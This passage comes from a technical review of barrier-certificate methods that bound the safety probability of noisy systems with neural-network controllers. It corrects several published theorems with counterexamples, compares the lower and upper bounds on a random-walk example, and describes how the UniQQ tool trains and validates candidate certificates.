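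*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later co-written by Peixin Wang and Luke Ong, who also co-wrote the paper discussed here, compares related conditions and has the inequality in the correct direction. It studies the probability that a system reaches a target set before it leaves a safe set. One of its theorems uses the same factor below 1 and requires the function to be at most 1 on the target. If the target is Su and the system cannot leave its state space, this is the repaired theorem.

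### Conditions over k steps

k-induction, which rescued a flawed candidate in the worst-case setting, also has a version for probabilities. Zhi and colleagues build on work by Anand, Murali and colleagues from 2022. They keep conditions 1 to 3 and replace the fourth by two conditions, for a constant c ≥ 0 and for every state s, including the unsafe ones:

E[B(s_1)] ≤ B(s) + c and E[B(s_k)] ≤ B(s).

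On average, B may rise by up to c in a single step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than at the start. The safety probability is then at least

1 − kB(s0) − k(k − 1)c/2.

The proof splits the sequence B(s_0), B(s_1), B(s_2), … into k subsequences. For i = 0, …, k − 1, the i-th subsequence starts at step i and takes every k-th value from there. By the k-step condition, each subsequence is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the i-th subsequence ever reaches 1 is at most the expected value of its first term, which is at most B(s_0) + ic. Every step belongs to one of the subsequences, so if the system ever enters S_u, at least one subsequence reaches 1. The probability of ever entering S_u is therefore at most the sum of the k bounds, which is kB(s_0) + k(k − 1)c/2.

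The printed proof first freezes the sequence when it enters Su for the first time. This step does not work because freezing can break the k-step condition. Suppose k = 2 and the system moves from a state with B = 0.5 to an unsafe state with B = 1, then to a state with B = 0. B falls over the two steps, but the frozen sequence rises from 0.5 to 1. The theorem still holds because both new conditions hold on all states, which makes the freezing unnecessary.

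As an example, take a slightly wrong candidate for the walk, with the values 0, 1/15, 1/4, 7/15 and 1. It fails the ordinary condition, because the expected next value from state 1 is 1/12, more than 1/15. Over two steps, however, its expected value does not rise from any state. The largest rise in one step is 1/30, from state 3. With k = 2 and c = 1/30, the bound for state 1 is

1 − 2/15 − 1/30 = 5/6,

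compared with the true 14/15.

Any k-inductive certificate of this kind can be turned into an ordinary one that is at least as good. Let

W(s) = B(s) + E[B(s_1)] + … + E[B(s_{k−1})],

with all expectations starting from s. After one step, the expected value of W has lost the term B(s) and gained E[B(s_k)], which is no larger. So W satisfies the ordinary transition condition, and it is at least 1 on Su because B is. In the example, W(1) = 1/15 + 1/12 = 3/20, so the bound improves from 5/6 to 17/20. The advantage of k-induction is therefore practical. B may be a function that a small network can represent, while W contains averages over several steps of noise.

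The k-inductive upper bound, Theorem 10 of Zhi and colleagues, is wrong. It repeats the impossible condition on Su, but it fails even without it. What remains is 0 ≤ B ≤ 1, a constant c ≤ 0 with E[B(s_1)] ≥ B(s) + c for every state, and

B(s) ≤ γ^k E[B(s_k)] for every s outside Su.

According to the theorem, the probability of safety is then at most 1 − kB(s0) − k(k − 1)c/2. For the walk, let B take the values 0, 0.06, 0.19, 0.45 and 1 at states 0 to 4, with k = 2, γ = 0.99 and c = 0. All the remaining conditions hold. For instance, the expected value of B two steps after state 3 is 0.46, and 0.99² × 0.46 ≈ 0.451 is above 0.45, the value of B at state 3. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of safety from state 1 would be 1 − 0.12 = 88 percent, but the true probability is 93.3 percent.

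The claimed upper bound on the safety probability can even be negative. Suppose a system is certain to crash in its first step and then stays where it is, and let B be 0.8 before the crash and 1 after it. With k = 2, γ = 0.9 and c = 0, the conditions hold because 0.8 is below 0.81, but the bound is −0.6.

The error is in one line of the proof, which again splits the sequence into k subsequences. For the lower bound on safety, k probabilities can be added because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the upper bound, the proof requires the probability of failure to be at least a sum of k terms. But each term is a lower bound on the probability of the same event, that the system ever fails, so the sum counts this event k times.

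We get a simpler, correct bound by observing the system only at steps 0, k, 2k and so on. The k-step condition is then the ordinary scaled condition for this slower system, with γ^k in place of γ. By the repaired Theorem 3, the slower system enters Su with probability at least B(s0). Whenever it does, the original system does too. The original system is therefore safe with probability at most 1 − B(s0), a bound that doesn't involve the factor k or require c. In the example, this gives the correct bound of 94 percent.

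### When can a certificate always succeed?

The smallest certificate V equals the true probability of failure, so every true lower bound on safety has a certificate. For upper bounds, the best B under the scaled condition is the expected value of γ^κ, which approaches V as γ approaches 1. If the true probability of failure from a single start s0 is strictly above a threshold p, then there is some γ below 1 and a valid B with B(s0) ≥ p. For a set of starting states, a single γ must work for all of them, and Cao, Wang and colleagues still listed whether this is always possible as an open question in 2025.

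In *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue (2026) recounts that he and Ong had proved that such a certificate exists for any compact initial set, provided that the true probability is strictly above the threshold from every initial state. Their certificate may be discontinuous, which makes it hard to approximate with a polynomial or a neural network. Xue's new theorem provides a continuous one. The results concern the probability of reaching a target before leaving a safe set, so with Su as the target they are relevant to upper bounds on the safety probability.

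Xue writes the transition condition with an extra constant β ≥ 0, as β + v(s) ≤ γE[v(next)], and adjusts the other conditions to match. The constant makes the condition look more general than it is. Substituting

B = ((1 − γ)v + β)/(1 − γ + β)

turns it back into B(s) ≤ γE[B(next)], with B ≥ p on the initial set, B ≤ 1 on the target and B ≤ 0 outside the safe set. The real advance is the continuity, for which Xue approximates the certificate with jumps by continuous functions from below. The approximation is close except on a set of small volume. He assumes that, from every state where the transition condition applies, the system has only a small probability of landing in a set of small volume, so the average error is small too.

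The running example satisfies this assumption, because its next state is spread evenly over an interval of length r. Many systems with noise in the observed state do not satisfy it. For example, a pendulum's state is two numbers, but its controller outputs only one, the torque. From a given state, the noise can only change the torque, so the possible next states lie on a curve. The curve has zero area, but the system lands on it with probability one. The assumption also fails wherever the controller's output doesn't change with the noise, since the next state is then a single point. For such systems, Xue's theorem does not guarantee that a continuous certificate exists, although one may exist.

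For systems described by polynomials, Xue searches for polynomial certificates by convex optimization and proves that, under the same assumptions, the search succeeds if the degree is high enough. In his first test system, the smallest simulated success rate over 10,000 sampled starting states was 0.8445, and he certified 0.83 with γ = 0.9999 and degree 16. In the second, the smallest simulated rate was 0.5815, and he certified 0.55 with degree 18.

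With γ = 0.9, the search certified none of the thresholds tried in the first system at any degree up to 20. The lowest of these thresholds was 0.70. Higher degrees could not have helped, because some starting states are at least nine steps from the target even with the most favourable noise. The best possible certificate is the expected value of γ^κ, where κ is now the step at which the system reaches the target, so its value at those states is at most 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

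Cao, Wang and colleagues also describe a condition without the factor γ, for systems that are certain to end up either in the target or outside the safe set. The condition requires B ≤ E[B(next)] in between, B ≤ 1 on the target and B ≤ 0 outside the safe set, and for these systems it is both necessary and sufficient. The walk is such a system if state 4 is the target and state 0 counts as outside. The function (2^i − 1)/15 meets the condition, so the same function gives both a lower and an upper bound on safety, and both equal exactly 14/15 from state 1. For a system with a neural-network controller, this approach requires knowing where the system comes to rest safely and proving that it always ends up either there or in Su.

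If that is not known, a second function can replace γ. Cao, Wang and colleagues use a bounded function h alongside B and require B(s) ≤ E[h(next)] − h(s) at the states in between. Because h is bounded, the right-hand side stays bounded when summed over many steps, so B cannot on average stay above a fixed positive level for ever. This rules out the constant B = 1 in a system with a safe resting place. With no γ to choose, the conditions are linear in both functions, which makes it easier to search for polynomial B and h.

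### Persistent noise and a probability of zero

A system can have a positive safety probability over unlimited time only if its chance of failing shrinks over time. In the walk, this chance shrinks because the system may come to rest at 0, where the noise has no effect. The running example with r = 1.5 has no such state.

The argument used to prove that failure is certain at r = 1.01 also applies here, with blocks of two steps instead of eight. From any state between 0 and 1, two draws in a row below −4/3 lead to Su, and from any state between −1 and 0, two draws in a row above 4/3 do. Each such draw has probability 1/18, so the system fails in each block with probability at least 1/324. The chance that it is still safe after 10,000 steps is less than one in five million, and this chance approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

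V is therefore 1 at every state. Every valid B is at least V, so the bound 1 − B(s0) is at most zero, whatever network or training method is used. The same happens for every r above 1, with longer blocks when r is close to 1. The safety probability over unlimited time drops from 1 to 0 as r passes 1.

Cao, Wang and colleagues point out that systems with additive Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set also leave that set almost surely, from every starting state. Chen and colleagues consider unlimited-time safety hard to achieve for most practical systems, and say this is why researchers moved to fixed horizons.

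Some systems need to stay safe only until they finish a task. In one system that Cao, Wang and colleagues tested, the state eventually leaves the safe disc. A condition that requires a positive probability of staying in the disc forever failed at every threshold they tried, even 0.15. With the scaled condition, they proved that the system reaches its target before leaving the disc with probability at least 0.65. For a system whose task has no natural end, such as a controller that has to keep a pendulum upright, the remaining option is to bound the probability of failure within T steps.

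## Proof of a safety probability over a fixed number of steps

If the noise never dies out, the expected value of B has to rise somewhere. Even a small rise per step adds up without limit over unlimited time, but over T steps the total rise has a known bound. If B starts at 0.1 and its expected value rises by at most 0.01 per step, the system enters Su within 20 steps with probability at most 0.1 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.3.

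### The linear bound

Suppose that B is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 on Su, and that for some constant c ≥ 0

E[B(next)] ≤ B(s) + c for every s outside Su.

Then a system that starts at s0 stays out of Su for T steps with probability at least 1 − B(s0) − cT. This approach goes back to a 1967 book by Kushner and a 2012 paper by Steinhardt and Tedrake, according to *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025).

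The proof treats c as a subsidy to the gambler. A player who receives up to c euros per round for T rounds is no better off than one who receives all cT euros at the start. So let

Y_t = B(s_t) + (T − t)c for t = 0, …, T,

with B frozen when the system enters Su. In each step B rises by at most c on average while the reserve (T − t)c shrinks by c, so Y is a nonnegative supermartingale. If the system enters Su by step T, then Y is at least 1 at that moment. By Ville's inequality the probability of this is at most Y_0 = B(s0) + cT.

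Theorem 4 of Zhi and colleagues is this bound with a threshold λ in place of 1. The two versions are equivalent, since one can divide B and c by λ. The theorem is correct, but its printed proof has an error. The proof uses the reserve (κ − t)c, where κ is the step at which the system first enters Su. Because κ is unknown at step t, and infinite if the system never fails, the resulting sequence is not a supermartingale. Replacing κ with T fixes the proof.

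In the running example with r = 1.5, every valid bound for unlimited time is zero. Let B(s) = s². Its expected next value is 0.25s² + 0.1875, so B rises by 0.1875 − 0.75s² on average. This average rise is largest at s = 0, so c = 0.1875. From s0 = 0, the system is safe for three steps with probability at least 1 − 3 × 0.1875 = 43.75 percent. For five steps the bound is 6.25 percent, and from six steps on it is negative.

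These figures are poor mainly because s² is a poor certificate. For B(s) = s⁴ the expected next value is

0.0625s⁴ + 0.28125s² + 0.0633,

and the largest average rise is only 0.0844, at s² = 0.15. The bound for three steps from s0 = 0 improves to 74.6 percent, and for ten steps it is still 15.6 percent. The fourth power is smaller than the square in the middle of the safe region, where the system spends most of its time, and both equal 1 at the edge of Su.

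### An allowance that shrinks as B grows

The linear bound charges the full c at every step, although s² rises on average only where |s| is below 0.5 and falls everywhere else. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, use a condition that takes this into account, which they also credit to Kushner:

E[B(next)] ≤ B(s)/α + β for every s outside Su,

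with α ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ β < 1. As before, B is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 on Su. With α = 1 this is the linear case. With α > 1, B may rise on average only while it is below the level

m = αβ/(α − 1),

and above m it has to fall. The guarantee depends on whether this level lies above or below 1, the value that marks the unsafe set.

If m ≥ 1, the safety probability over T steps is at least

1 − m + (m − B(s0))α^(−T).

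If m ≤ 1, it is at least

(1 − B(s0))(1 − β)^T.

To derive the exponential formula for m ≥ 1, let v_n(s) again be the probability that a system starting at s enters Su within n steps. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that v_n ≤ a_n B + b_n at every state, for suitable numbers a_n and b_n. For n = 0 this holds with a_0 = 1 and b_0 = 0, because B is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 on Su. Outside Su,

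v_{n+1}(s) = E[v_n(next)] ≤ a_n E[B(next)] + b_n ≤ (a_n/α)B(s) + b_n + a_n β,

so the next pair of numbers is a_{n+1} = a_n/α and b_{n+1} = b_n + a_n β. On Su the failure has already happened, so v_{n+1} = 1, and the bound there has to be at least 1 as well. Since B ≥ 1 on Su, it is enough that a_{n+1} + b_{n+1} ≥ 1. This sum starts at 1 and changes in each step by a_n(β − 1 + 1/α). It therefore stays at 1 or above exactly when β ≥ 1 − 1/α, which for α > 1 is the same as m ≥ 1. After T steps a_T = α^(−T) and b_T = m(1 − α^(−T)), and subtracting a_T B(s0) + b_T from 1 gives the formula.

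If m ≤ 1, then 1/α ≤ 1 − β. Since B is never negative, the condition implies the weaker one

E[B(next)] ≤ (1 − β)B(s) + β,

which one can rewrite as E[1 − B(next)] ≥ (1 − β)(1 − B(s)). In other words, 1 − B loses at most a fraction β of its value per step on average. Let p_n(s) be the probability of staying safe for n steps from s. At n = 0 we have p_0 ≥ 1 − B everywhere. If p_n ≥ (1 − β)^n (1 − B), then outside Su

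p_{n+1}(s) = E[p_n(next)] ≥ (1 − β)^n E[1 − B(next)] ≥ (1 − β)^(n+1) (1 − B(s)).

On Su, p_{n+1} is 0 and 1 − B is at most 0, so the inequality holds there too. By induction it holds for every n, which proves the product formula.

For B(s) = s² in the running example, α = 4 and β = r²/12 satisfy the condition with equality. Then m = r²/9, which is below 1 for every radius allowed in the example, so the product formula applies. With r = 1.5 and s0 = 0, it gives 0.8125^T, which is 53.6 percent for three steps, 35.4 percent for five and 12.5 percent for ten. The linear bound gave 43.75 percent for three steps, 6.25 percent for five and no guarantee for ten. The product never reaches zero, whereas the exponential formula does once T is large enough, unless m is exactly 1.

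Santoyo and colleagues look for polynomial certificates by convex optimization. The problem is not convex if α is one of the unknowns, so they try a range of values of α and solve a separate problem for each. In each, they minimize the sum of β and the upper limit on B over S0, an objective they describe as a heuristic. The sum gives both numbers equal weight, but β counts roughly T times in the bound, so for long horizons a certificate with a smaller β and a larger upper limit may be better.

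*Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019), by the same three authors, proves similar bounds in continuous time. These bounds require the expected rate of change of B to be at most β − αB, and the product becomes (1 − B(s0))e^(−βT) when β/α ≤ 1.

Xue (2024), in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, extends the theorem to α between 0 and 1, where the factor 1/α is larger than 1, and allows β to be negative. The exponential formula then holds if β ≥ 1 − 1/α, by the same induction. This is useful for unstable systems. Suppose the distance from a target doubles in every step and the system fails at distance 1. With B equal to the distance, α = 0.5 and β = 0, a system that starts at 0.01 fails within three steps with probability at most 0.01 × 2³ = 8 percent. Even with B capped at 1, the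 linear bound needs c = 0.5 and gives no guarantee beyond the first step.

Xue correctly calls his condition more expressive than Kushner's, because any function that satisfies Kushner's with some α > 1 also satisfies Xue's with 1/α. But switching to Xue's condition makes the bound worse. For s² in the running example, the factor changes from 1/4 to 4, and the bound on the probability of failure within three steps becomes 0.1875 × (1 + 4 + 16) ≈ 3.9.

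### A guarantee of 75 percent for a system that is certain to fail

Theorem 5 of Zhi and colleagues gives the exponential formula under the same transition condition, for any α > 0 and any real β, without separating the cases m > 1 and m < 1. Zhi and colleagues present the theorem as a new result for discrete-time systems with neural-network controllers, but Santoyo and colleagues had published the discrete-time version with both cases five years earlier.

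The running example with r = 1.5 shows that the distinction matters. B(s) = s² is nonnegative, at most 0.25 on S0 and at least 1 on Su, and it meets the transition condition with α = 4 and β = 0.1875. These are all the conditions of Theorem 5. Here m = 0.25, so the theorem promises that from s0 = 0 the system is safe for T steps with probability at least

0.75 + 0.25 × 4^(−T).

This is above 75 percent for every T, but the system is certain to fail eventually. Numerical integration gives a true safety probability of 73.8 percent for 15 steps, which is already below the claimed value, and about 11 percent for 100 steps.

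The proof wrongly applies the transition condition to the frozen sequence, because the condition covers only states outside Su. Once the system has entered Su, the frozen value of B stays at 1 or more, but the inequality would require a value of 1 to drop to at most 1/4 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. If m ≥ 1, a frozen value of 1 does satisfy the inequality, so the formula is correct in that case.

The 75 percent is a correct lower bound on the probability that the system is outside Su *at* step T. Without freezing, the inequality holds at every state of this example, and the expected value of s² after T steps from 0 is 0.25(1 − 4^(−T)). The bound then follows from Markov's inequality. A trajectory can enter Su and leave it before step T, and such a trajectory in effect counts as safe under the printed theorem.

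The repair is to check m and use the product formula when m is below 1. To rely on an exponential lower bound computed with UniQQ, one has to know both that the network meets the printed conditions and that β ≥ 1 − 1/α.

### Upper bounds and the same mistake

For an upper bound on the safety probability, B has to rise on average. Theorem 6 of Zhi and colleagues uses constants c ≥ 0 and β between 0 and 1, where β now limits B outside Su. It requires

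1. 0 ≤ B(s) ≤ β for every s outside Su,
2. B(s) ≤ 1 + β for every s in Su,
3. E[B(next)] ≥ B(s) + c for every s outside Su.

(It also sets a lower limit on B in Su, which the proof never uses.) According to the theorem, the safety probability over T steps is at most

1 − B(s0) − cT/2 + β.

A two-state chain refutes this. In the safe state, the system fails with probability 0.2 per step, and after a failure it stays in the unsafe state. Let B be β in the safe state and 1 + β in the unsafe one, for instance 0.5 and 1.5. From the safe state, B rises by 0.2 on average, so all the conditions hold with c = 0.2. For T = 9, the theorem's upper bound on the safety probability is 1 − 0.9 = 10 percent, but the true probability is 0.8⁹, or about 13.4 percent. The bound is zero for T = 10 and negative for larger T.

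The proof again applies the transition condition after the system has stopped. Its conclusion is that the expected frozen value of B rises by at least c in every step, but B rises only on trajectories that are still safe, and fewer and fewer of these remain.

A correct bound has to count the rise only while the system is safe. Let q_t be the probability that the system is still safe at step t. The expected frozen value of B rises in the step after t by at least c·q_t, and q_t ≥ q_T for every t up to T. After T steps this expected value is therefore at least B(s0) + cT·q_T. It is also at most β + (1 − q_T), because B is at most β outside Su and at most 1 + β in it. Combining the two gives

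q_T ≤ (1 + β − B(s0))/(1 + cT).

For the two-state chain and T = 9, the bound is 1/2.8, or about 35.7 percent. It is correct but loose, because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/T while the true probability shrinks exponentially.

Xue had already proved a valid linear bound of this kind. If the expected value of a function rises by at least b > 0 per step outside Su and the function never exceeds M, the safety probability over T steps is at most M minus the function's value at s0, divided by b(T + 1). This amounts to Markov's inequality for the time of failure. If the system fails after five steps on average, as the two-state chain does, the chance that it survives nine steps is at most 5/10. The repaired Theorem 6 is tighter here because it also uses the jump in B between the safe and unsafe states. (Xue and colleagues reprint Xue's linear formula with the sign of its numerator reversed,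 which would make the bound on a probability negative.)

Both formulas tend to zero as T grows, so a linear upper bound with c > 0 can exist only if the system is certain to fail eventually. For a system that may come to rest safely, such as the walk with two ends, c must be zero, and the repaired Theorem 6 then gives the same bound for every T.

### The refined upper bound of 2025

Chen and colleagues argued that the existing lower bounds restrict α and β more than necessary. In the induction above, a_n B + b_n must be at least 1 on the unsafe states Su. The usual way to ensure this is to require β ≥ 1 − 1/α, but larger values of B on Su can also ensure it. They proposed certificates that restrict α and β less.

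Xue and colleagues reverse the inequalities in this argument to obtain an upper bound on safety. For a given T, a factor q ≥ 0 and a real constant b, they require

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every s outside Su, and B(s) ≤ 1 for every s in Su,
2. E[B(next)] ≥ qB(s) + b for every s outside Su,
3. q^T B(s) + b(1 + q + … + q^(T−1)) ≤ 1 for every s in Su.

The safety probability over T steps is then at most

1 − q^T B(s0) − b(1 + q + … + q^(T−1)).

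In the induction, the expression in condition 3 must be at most 1 on Su for every number of steps up to T. The theorem assumes this only for T, but the other cases follow. Each further step replaces a value x by qx + b, and because q is not negative, repeating this moves the value in only one direction. The value starts at B(s) ≤ 1 and is at most 1 after T steps, so it never exceeds 1 in between.

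For the two-state chain, let B be 0 in the safe state and 1 in the unsafe one, with q = 0.8 and b = 0.2. All the conditions hold, and the bound equals the true safety probability, 0.8^T.

The repaired Theorem 6 is the special case q = 1. If B meets the conditions of Theorem 6, then (B − β)/(1 + cT) meets the refined conditions with b = c/(1 + cT), and the refined bound becomes (1 + β − B(s0))/(1 + cT). Choosing q below 1 allows an exponential decrease.

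In 2024 Xue considered reversing the signs in his lower-bound theorem and found that this never improves on the trivial bound. That version only allowed factors of 1 or more and restricted the constants instead of the values of B on Su. The refined theorem removes both limitations.

Xue and colleagues stress another advantage, that B no longer has to be bounded from below or above by a constant M that enters the formula. On an unbounded state space a polynomial is bounded only if it is constant, so the older theorem excluded useful polynomials. One of their tests uses a random walk that starts at −0.9, moves by a uniformly distributed amount between −1 and 1 in each step, and counts as safe while it is at most 0. For ten steps, a polynomial of degree 14 with q = 0.95 proves that the safety probability is at most 0.5141, and simulation gives 0.4794. A polynomial of degree 10 with the same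 q gives a looser upper bound of 0.8001.

Boundedness is not an obstacle for UniQQ, because a continuous network on a compact state space is always bounded. A second test is more relevant to UniQQ because both the old and the new condition apply there. In a population model with a safe disc of radius 2 and a horizon of 50 steps, a million simulated trajectories give a safety probability of 0.8141. With polynomials of degree 12, the new condition gives a proven upper bound of 0.8202, compared with 0.9445 for the old condition. The result depends heavily on the degree, and at degree 8 the new condition gives a bound of only 0.9886.

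### An exponential upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality

Theorem 7 of Zhi and colleagues obtains an exponential decrease in another way. Here B is at least 0 outside Su and negative on Su, and from every state outside Su it falls by at least ε > 0 on average. In addition, the change of B in a single step must always lie in a fixed interval [a, b]. The theorem states that the safety probability over T steps is at most

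exp(−2(εT − B(s0))²/(T(b − a)²)).

The proof adds the expected fall back to B by defining Y_t = B(s_t) + εt, stopped when the system enters Su. This process is a supermartingale. If the system is still safe at step T, then B is still at least 0, so Y has risen by at least εT − B(s0) since the start. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability that a supermartingale with bounded changes rises by a given positive amount, and this bound is the formula above.

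The amount has to be positive, so the bound requires T > B(s0)/ε. The proof includes this restriction but the theorem omits it, and without it the theorem is false. Take a countdown that starts at 10, decreases by 1 each step and becomes unsafe at −1. Let B be the number on the counter, with ε = 1 and [a, b] = [−1, 0]. For T = 1, the printed formula gives exp(−162), although the system is certain to be safe for ten steps. For T = 11, the formula applies and gives about 83 percent, while the true safety probability is zero.

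In the two-state chain, let B be 0 in the safe state and −1 in the unsafe one. Then ε = 0.2, the changes in B lie between −1 and 0, and the bound is exp(−0.08T). For nine steps it gives 48.7 percent, which is worse than the 35.7 percent of the repaired linear bound. For 30 steps it gives 9.1 percent, which is better than the linear bound's 14.3 percent but still far above the true value of 0.12 percent. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the average fall in B and the width of the interval containing its changes, so it ignores most of the information a certificate could contain about the system.

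### The bounds compared on the running example

How tight these bounds are depends on B as much as on the formula. For r = 1.5, one good function comes from the dynamic programming recursion. Let φ(s) be the probability that a system starting at s stays safe for two steps. Working out the integrals gives

φ(s) = 71/72 − s²/18 for |s| ≤ 1/2,
φ(s) = 41/36 − |s|/3 for 1/2 < |s| < 1,

and φ = 0 on Su. The expected next value of φ is the probability of staying safe for three steps, and outside Su it lies between 0.9777φ(s) and 0.9781φ(s).

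The lower of these two factors gives a lower bound on safety. Let B = 1 − φ(s)/φ(0), which is 0 at s = 0, equals 1 on Su and satisfies the condition for the product formula with β = 0.0223. The higher factor gives an upper bound through the refined theorem. Let B = 1 − (36/29)φ(s), where 29/36 is the value that φ approaches at the edge of Su. This B is at most 0 outside Su, equals 1 on Su and satisfies the refined conditions with q = 0.9781 and b = 0.0219.

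A natural certificate for the repaired Theorems 6 and 7 uses the expected number of steps until failure. Numerical integration gives 46.8 steps from s = 0 and 38.4 from just inside the edge of Su. The repaired Theorem 6 then yields 46.8/(38.4 + T). Theorem 7 applies only when T ≥ 9.

The table gives bounds on the safety probability from s0 = 0. Lower bounds are rounded down and upper bounds up. A lower bound of 0 or an upper bound of 1 gives no useful information.

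| Bound | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower: linear, B = s² | 0.437 | 0.062 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower: product, B = s², β = 0.1875 | 0.536 | 0.354 | 0.125 | below 0.001 |
| Lower: linear, B = s⁴ | 0.746 | 0.578 | 0.156 | 0 |
| Lower: product, B = s⁴, β = 0.087 | 0.761 | 0.634 | 0.402 | below 0.001 |
| Lower: product, B from φ | 0.934 | 0.893 | 0.798 | 0.104 |
| True value (numerical integration) | 0.965 | 0.922 | 0.825 | 0.111 |
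| Upper: refined theorem, B from φ | 1 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.134 |
| Upper: repaired Theorem 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.967 | 0.338 |
| Upper: Theorem 7 | does not apply | does not apply | above 0.999 | 0.946 |

For short horizons, replacing s² with s⁴ helps more than replacing the linear formula with the product. For 100 steps, only the certificates built from φ give a useful range, from 10.4 to 13.4 percent. The upper bounds are weak at first because their certificates must work from every safe state, including those near the edge, where failure is more likely than from s0 = 0.

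The values in the table are for a start at the centre of S0. A guarantee for the whole initial set has to use the worst start, |s0| = 0.5. There the product bound shrinks by a quarter for s², because B(s0) is 0.25, by a sixteenth for s⁴, and by about 1.4 percent for φ.

A ReLU network can only approximate the certificate built from φ, because the certificate's value jumps from about 0.18 just outside Su to 1 on Su. The network can come close by rising steeply in a thin band just outside Su, but this gives it a large Lipschitz constant, so checking the certificate conditions takes a much finer grid.

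## Training a candidate certificate

The theorems give the conditions for a certificate but not a way to find one. The certificates for the running example were calculated by hand, which is impractical for a system with several state variables and a large network as its controller. UniQQ instead trains a second network to meet the conditions at a finite set of states. The trained network is only a candidate, because it can meet every condition at those states and still violate one at a state between them.

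The running example with r = 1.4 shows how badly this can go wrong. Take the nine grid states −2, −1.5, −1, …, 2 and the small network

B(s) = 20 ReLU(s − 0.95) + 20 ReLU(−s − 0.95),

which is 0 for |s| ≤ 0.95 and reaches 1 at |s| = 1. It is never negative, it is 0 on S0, and it is at least 1 on Su. The grid states outside Su are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. From these the system can get no further from zero than 0.25 + 0.7 = 0.95, where B is still 0. So B meets all four conditions for the unlimited-time lower bound at every grid state, with ε = 0. If it met them everywhere, the system would be safe for ever with probability 1. In fact the system is certain to fail. The transition condition breaks at s = 0.9, for example, where B is 0 but its expected next value is 2/7.

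### The counterexample-guided loop

To deal with this, Zhi and colleagues alternate between training and checking, a method known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) traces the method to research on writing software automatically. A learner guesses a solution from finitely many points, and a verifier checks the guess on the whole domain. If the guess is wrong, the verifier returns points where the guess fails, and the learner tries again with these added. Abate admits that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive, but finds that it works on many different problems.

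UniQQ lays a grid over the state space so that every state is within distance τ of a grid state. It trains B on the grid, then validates it by computing bounds that cover all states. If validation succeeds, B is a certificate. Otherwise, UniQQ adds the violating states to the training set, makes the grid finer and trains again, until a candidate passes or time runs out.

For the example with r = 1.4, validation would return states such as 0.9. Retraining would raise B there, but the system can get close to 0.9 from 0.5, so the expected next value of B from 0.5 would also rise, and B would have to increase at 0.5. Every valid B for this system is at least 1 at every state, so with ε below 1 the loop can only end by running out of time.

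A finer grid also requires more computation. With 100 values per coordinate, a pendulum, which has two state variables, needs ten thousand grid states, and a pole balanced on a cart, which has four, needs a hundred million.

### The loss, term by term

For the unlimited-time lower bound, Zhi and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of five terms. Four of them measure how far B violates the four conditions:

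- L1 is the average of max(−B(s), 0) over all grid states.
- L2 is the average of max(B(s) − ε, 0) over the grid states in S0.
- L3 is the average of max(1 − B(s), 0) over the grid states in Su.
- L4 is the average of max(B̄(s) − B(s) + ζ, 0) over the grid states outside Su.

Here B̄(s) estimates E[B(next)]. To compute it, UniQQ draws N values of δ from μ, finds the successor f(s, π(s + δ)) for each, and averages B over the successors. The noise in the observed state enters the training through this average. The constant ζ > 0 is a margin.

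For example, let r = 0.8, ε = 0.3 and ζ = 0.01, and suppose training has reached B(s) = |s| − 0.1. Let the sampled noise values be −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 at every grid state. From s = 0, the successors are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, where B is 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. The average is B̄(0) = 0.1, so the violation is B̄(0) − B(0) + ζ = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21. From s = 0.5, the successors are 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05, and the average is B̄(0.5) = 0.175. This is below B(0.5) = 0.4 by more than ζ, so there is no violation. The table shows the contribution of each state, with a dash where a term does not apply.

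| State | B(s) | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | – | 0.21 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | – | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.9 | 0 | – | 0.1 | – |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| −2 and 2 | 1.9 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Average | | 0.011 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.070 |

With all four weights equal to 1, these terms add up to 0.181. Adding 0.1 to B would remove L1 and L3 but double L2, and the total would rise to 0.203. To lower the total, the network has to become flat in the middle and steep near the edge of Su.

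The function 10 ReLU(s − 0.9) + 10 ReLU(−s − 0.9) has this shape. For r = 0.8 it is a valid certificate with ε = 0, because from any state outside Su the next state is within 0.9 of zero, where B is 0. Its loss is still not zero, because both B and B̄ are 0 at the grid states −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which makes L4 equal to the margin, 0.01.

No other choice of B avoids this problem. At the state where B is lowest, the expected next value of B cannot be lower, so it cannot fall by ζ. The margin can hold at every grid state only if B dips lower between them. UniQQ's validation also requires a margin at every grid state outside Su, and that margin is larger than any difference in B between a state and the nearest grid state, which rules out such dips. As printed, the check therefore rejects every certificate that would prove a positive probability of safety over unlimited time. One repair is to drop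 the transition condition on a safe region that the system provably never leaves. The worst-case certificate does not have this problem because λ allows a margin where B is negative, and the constants c and β allow one for the lower bounds over T steps.

A small loss is weak evidence that the candidate is valid. The loss terms are averages, so one violating state among a million adds only a millionth of its violation. B̄ also has a sampling error. At s = 0.5, the exact expected value is 0.178, slightly above the 0.175 from the four draws.

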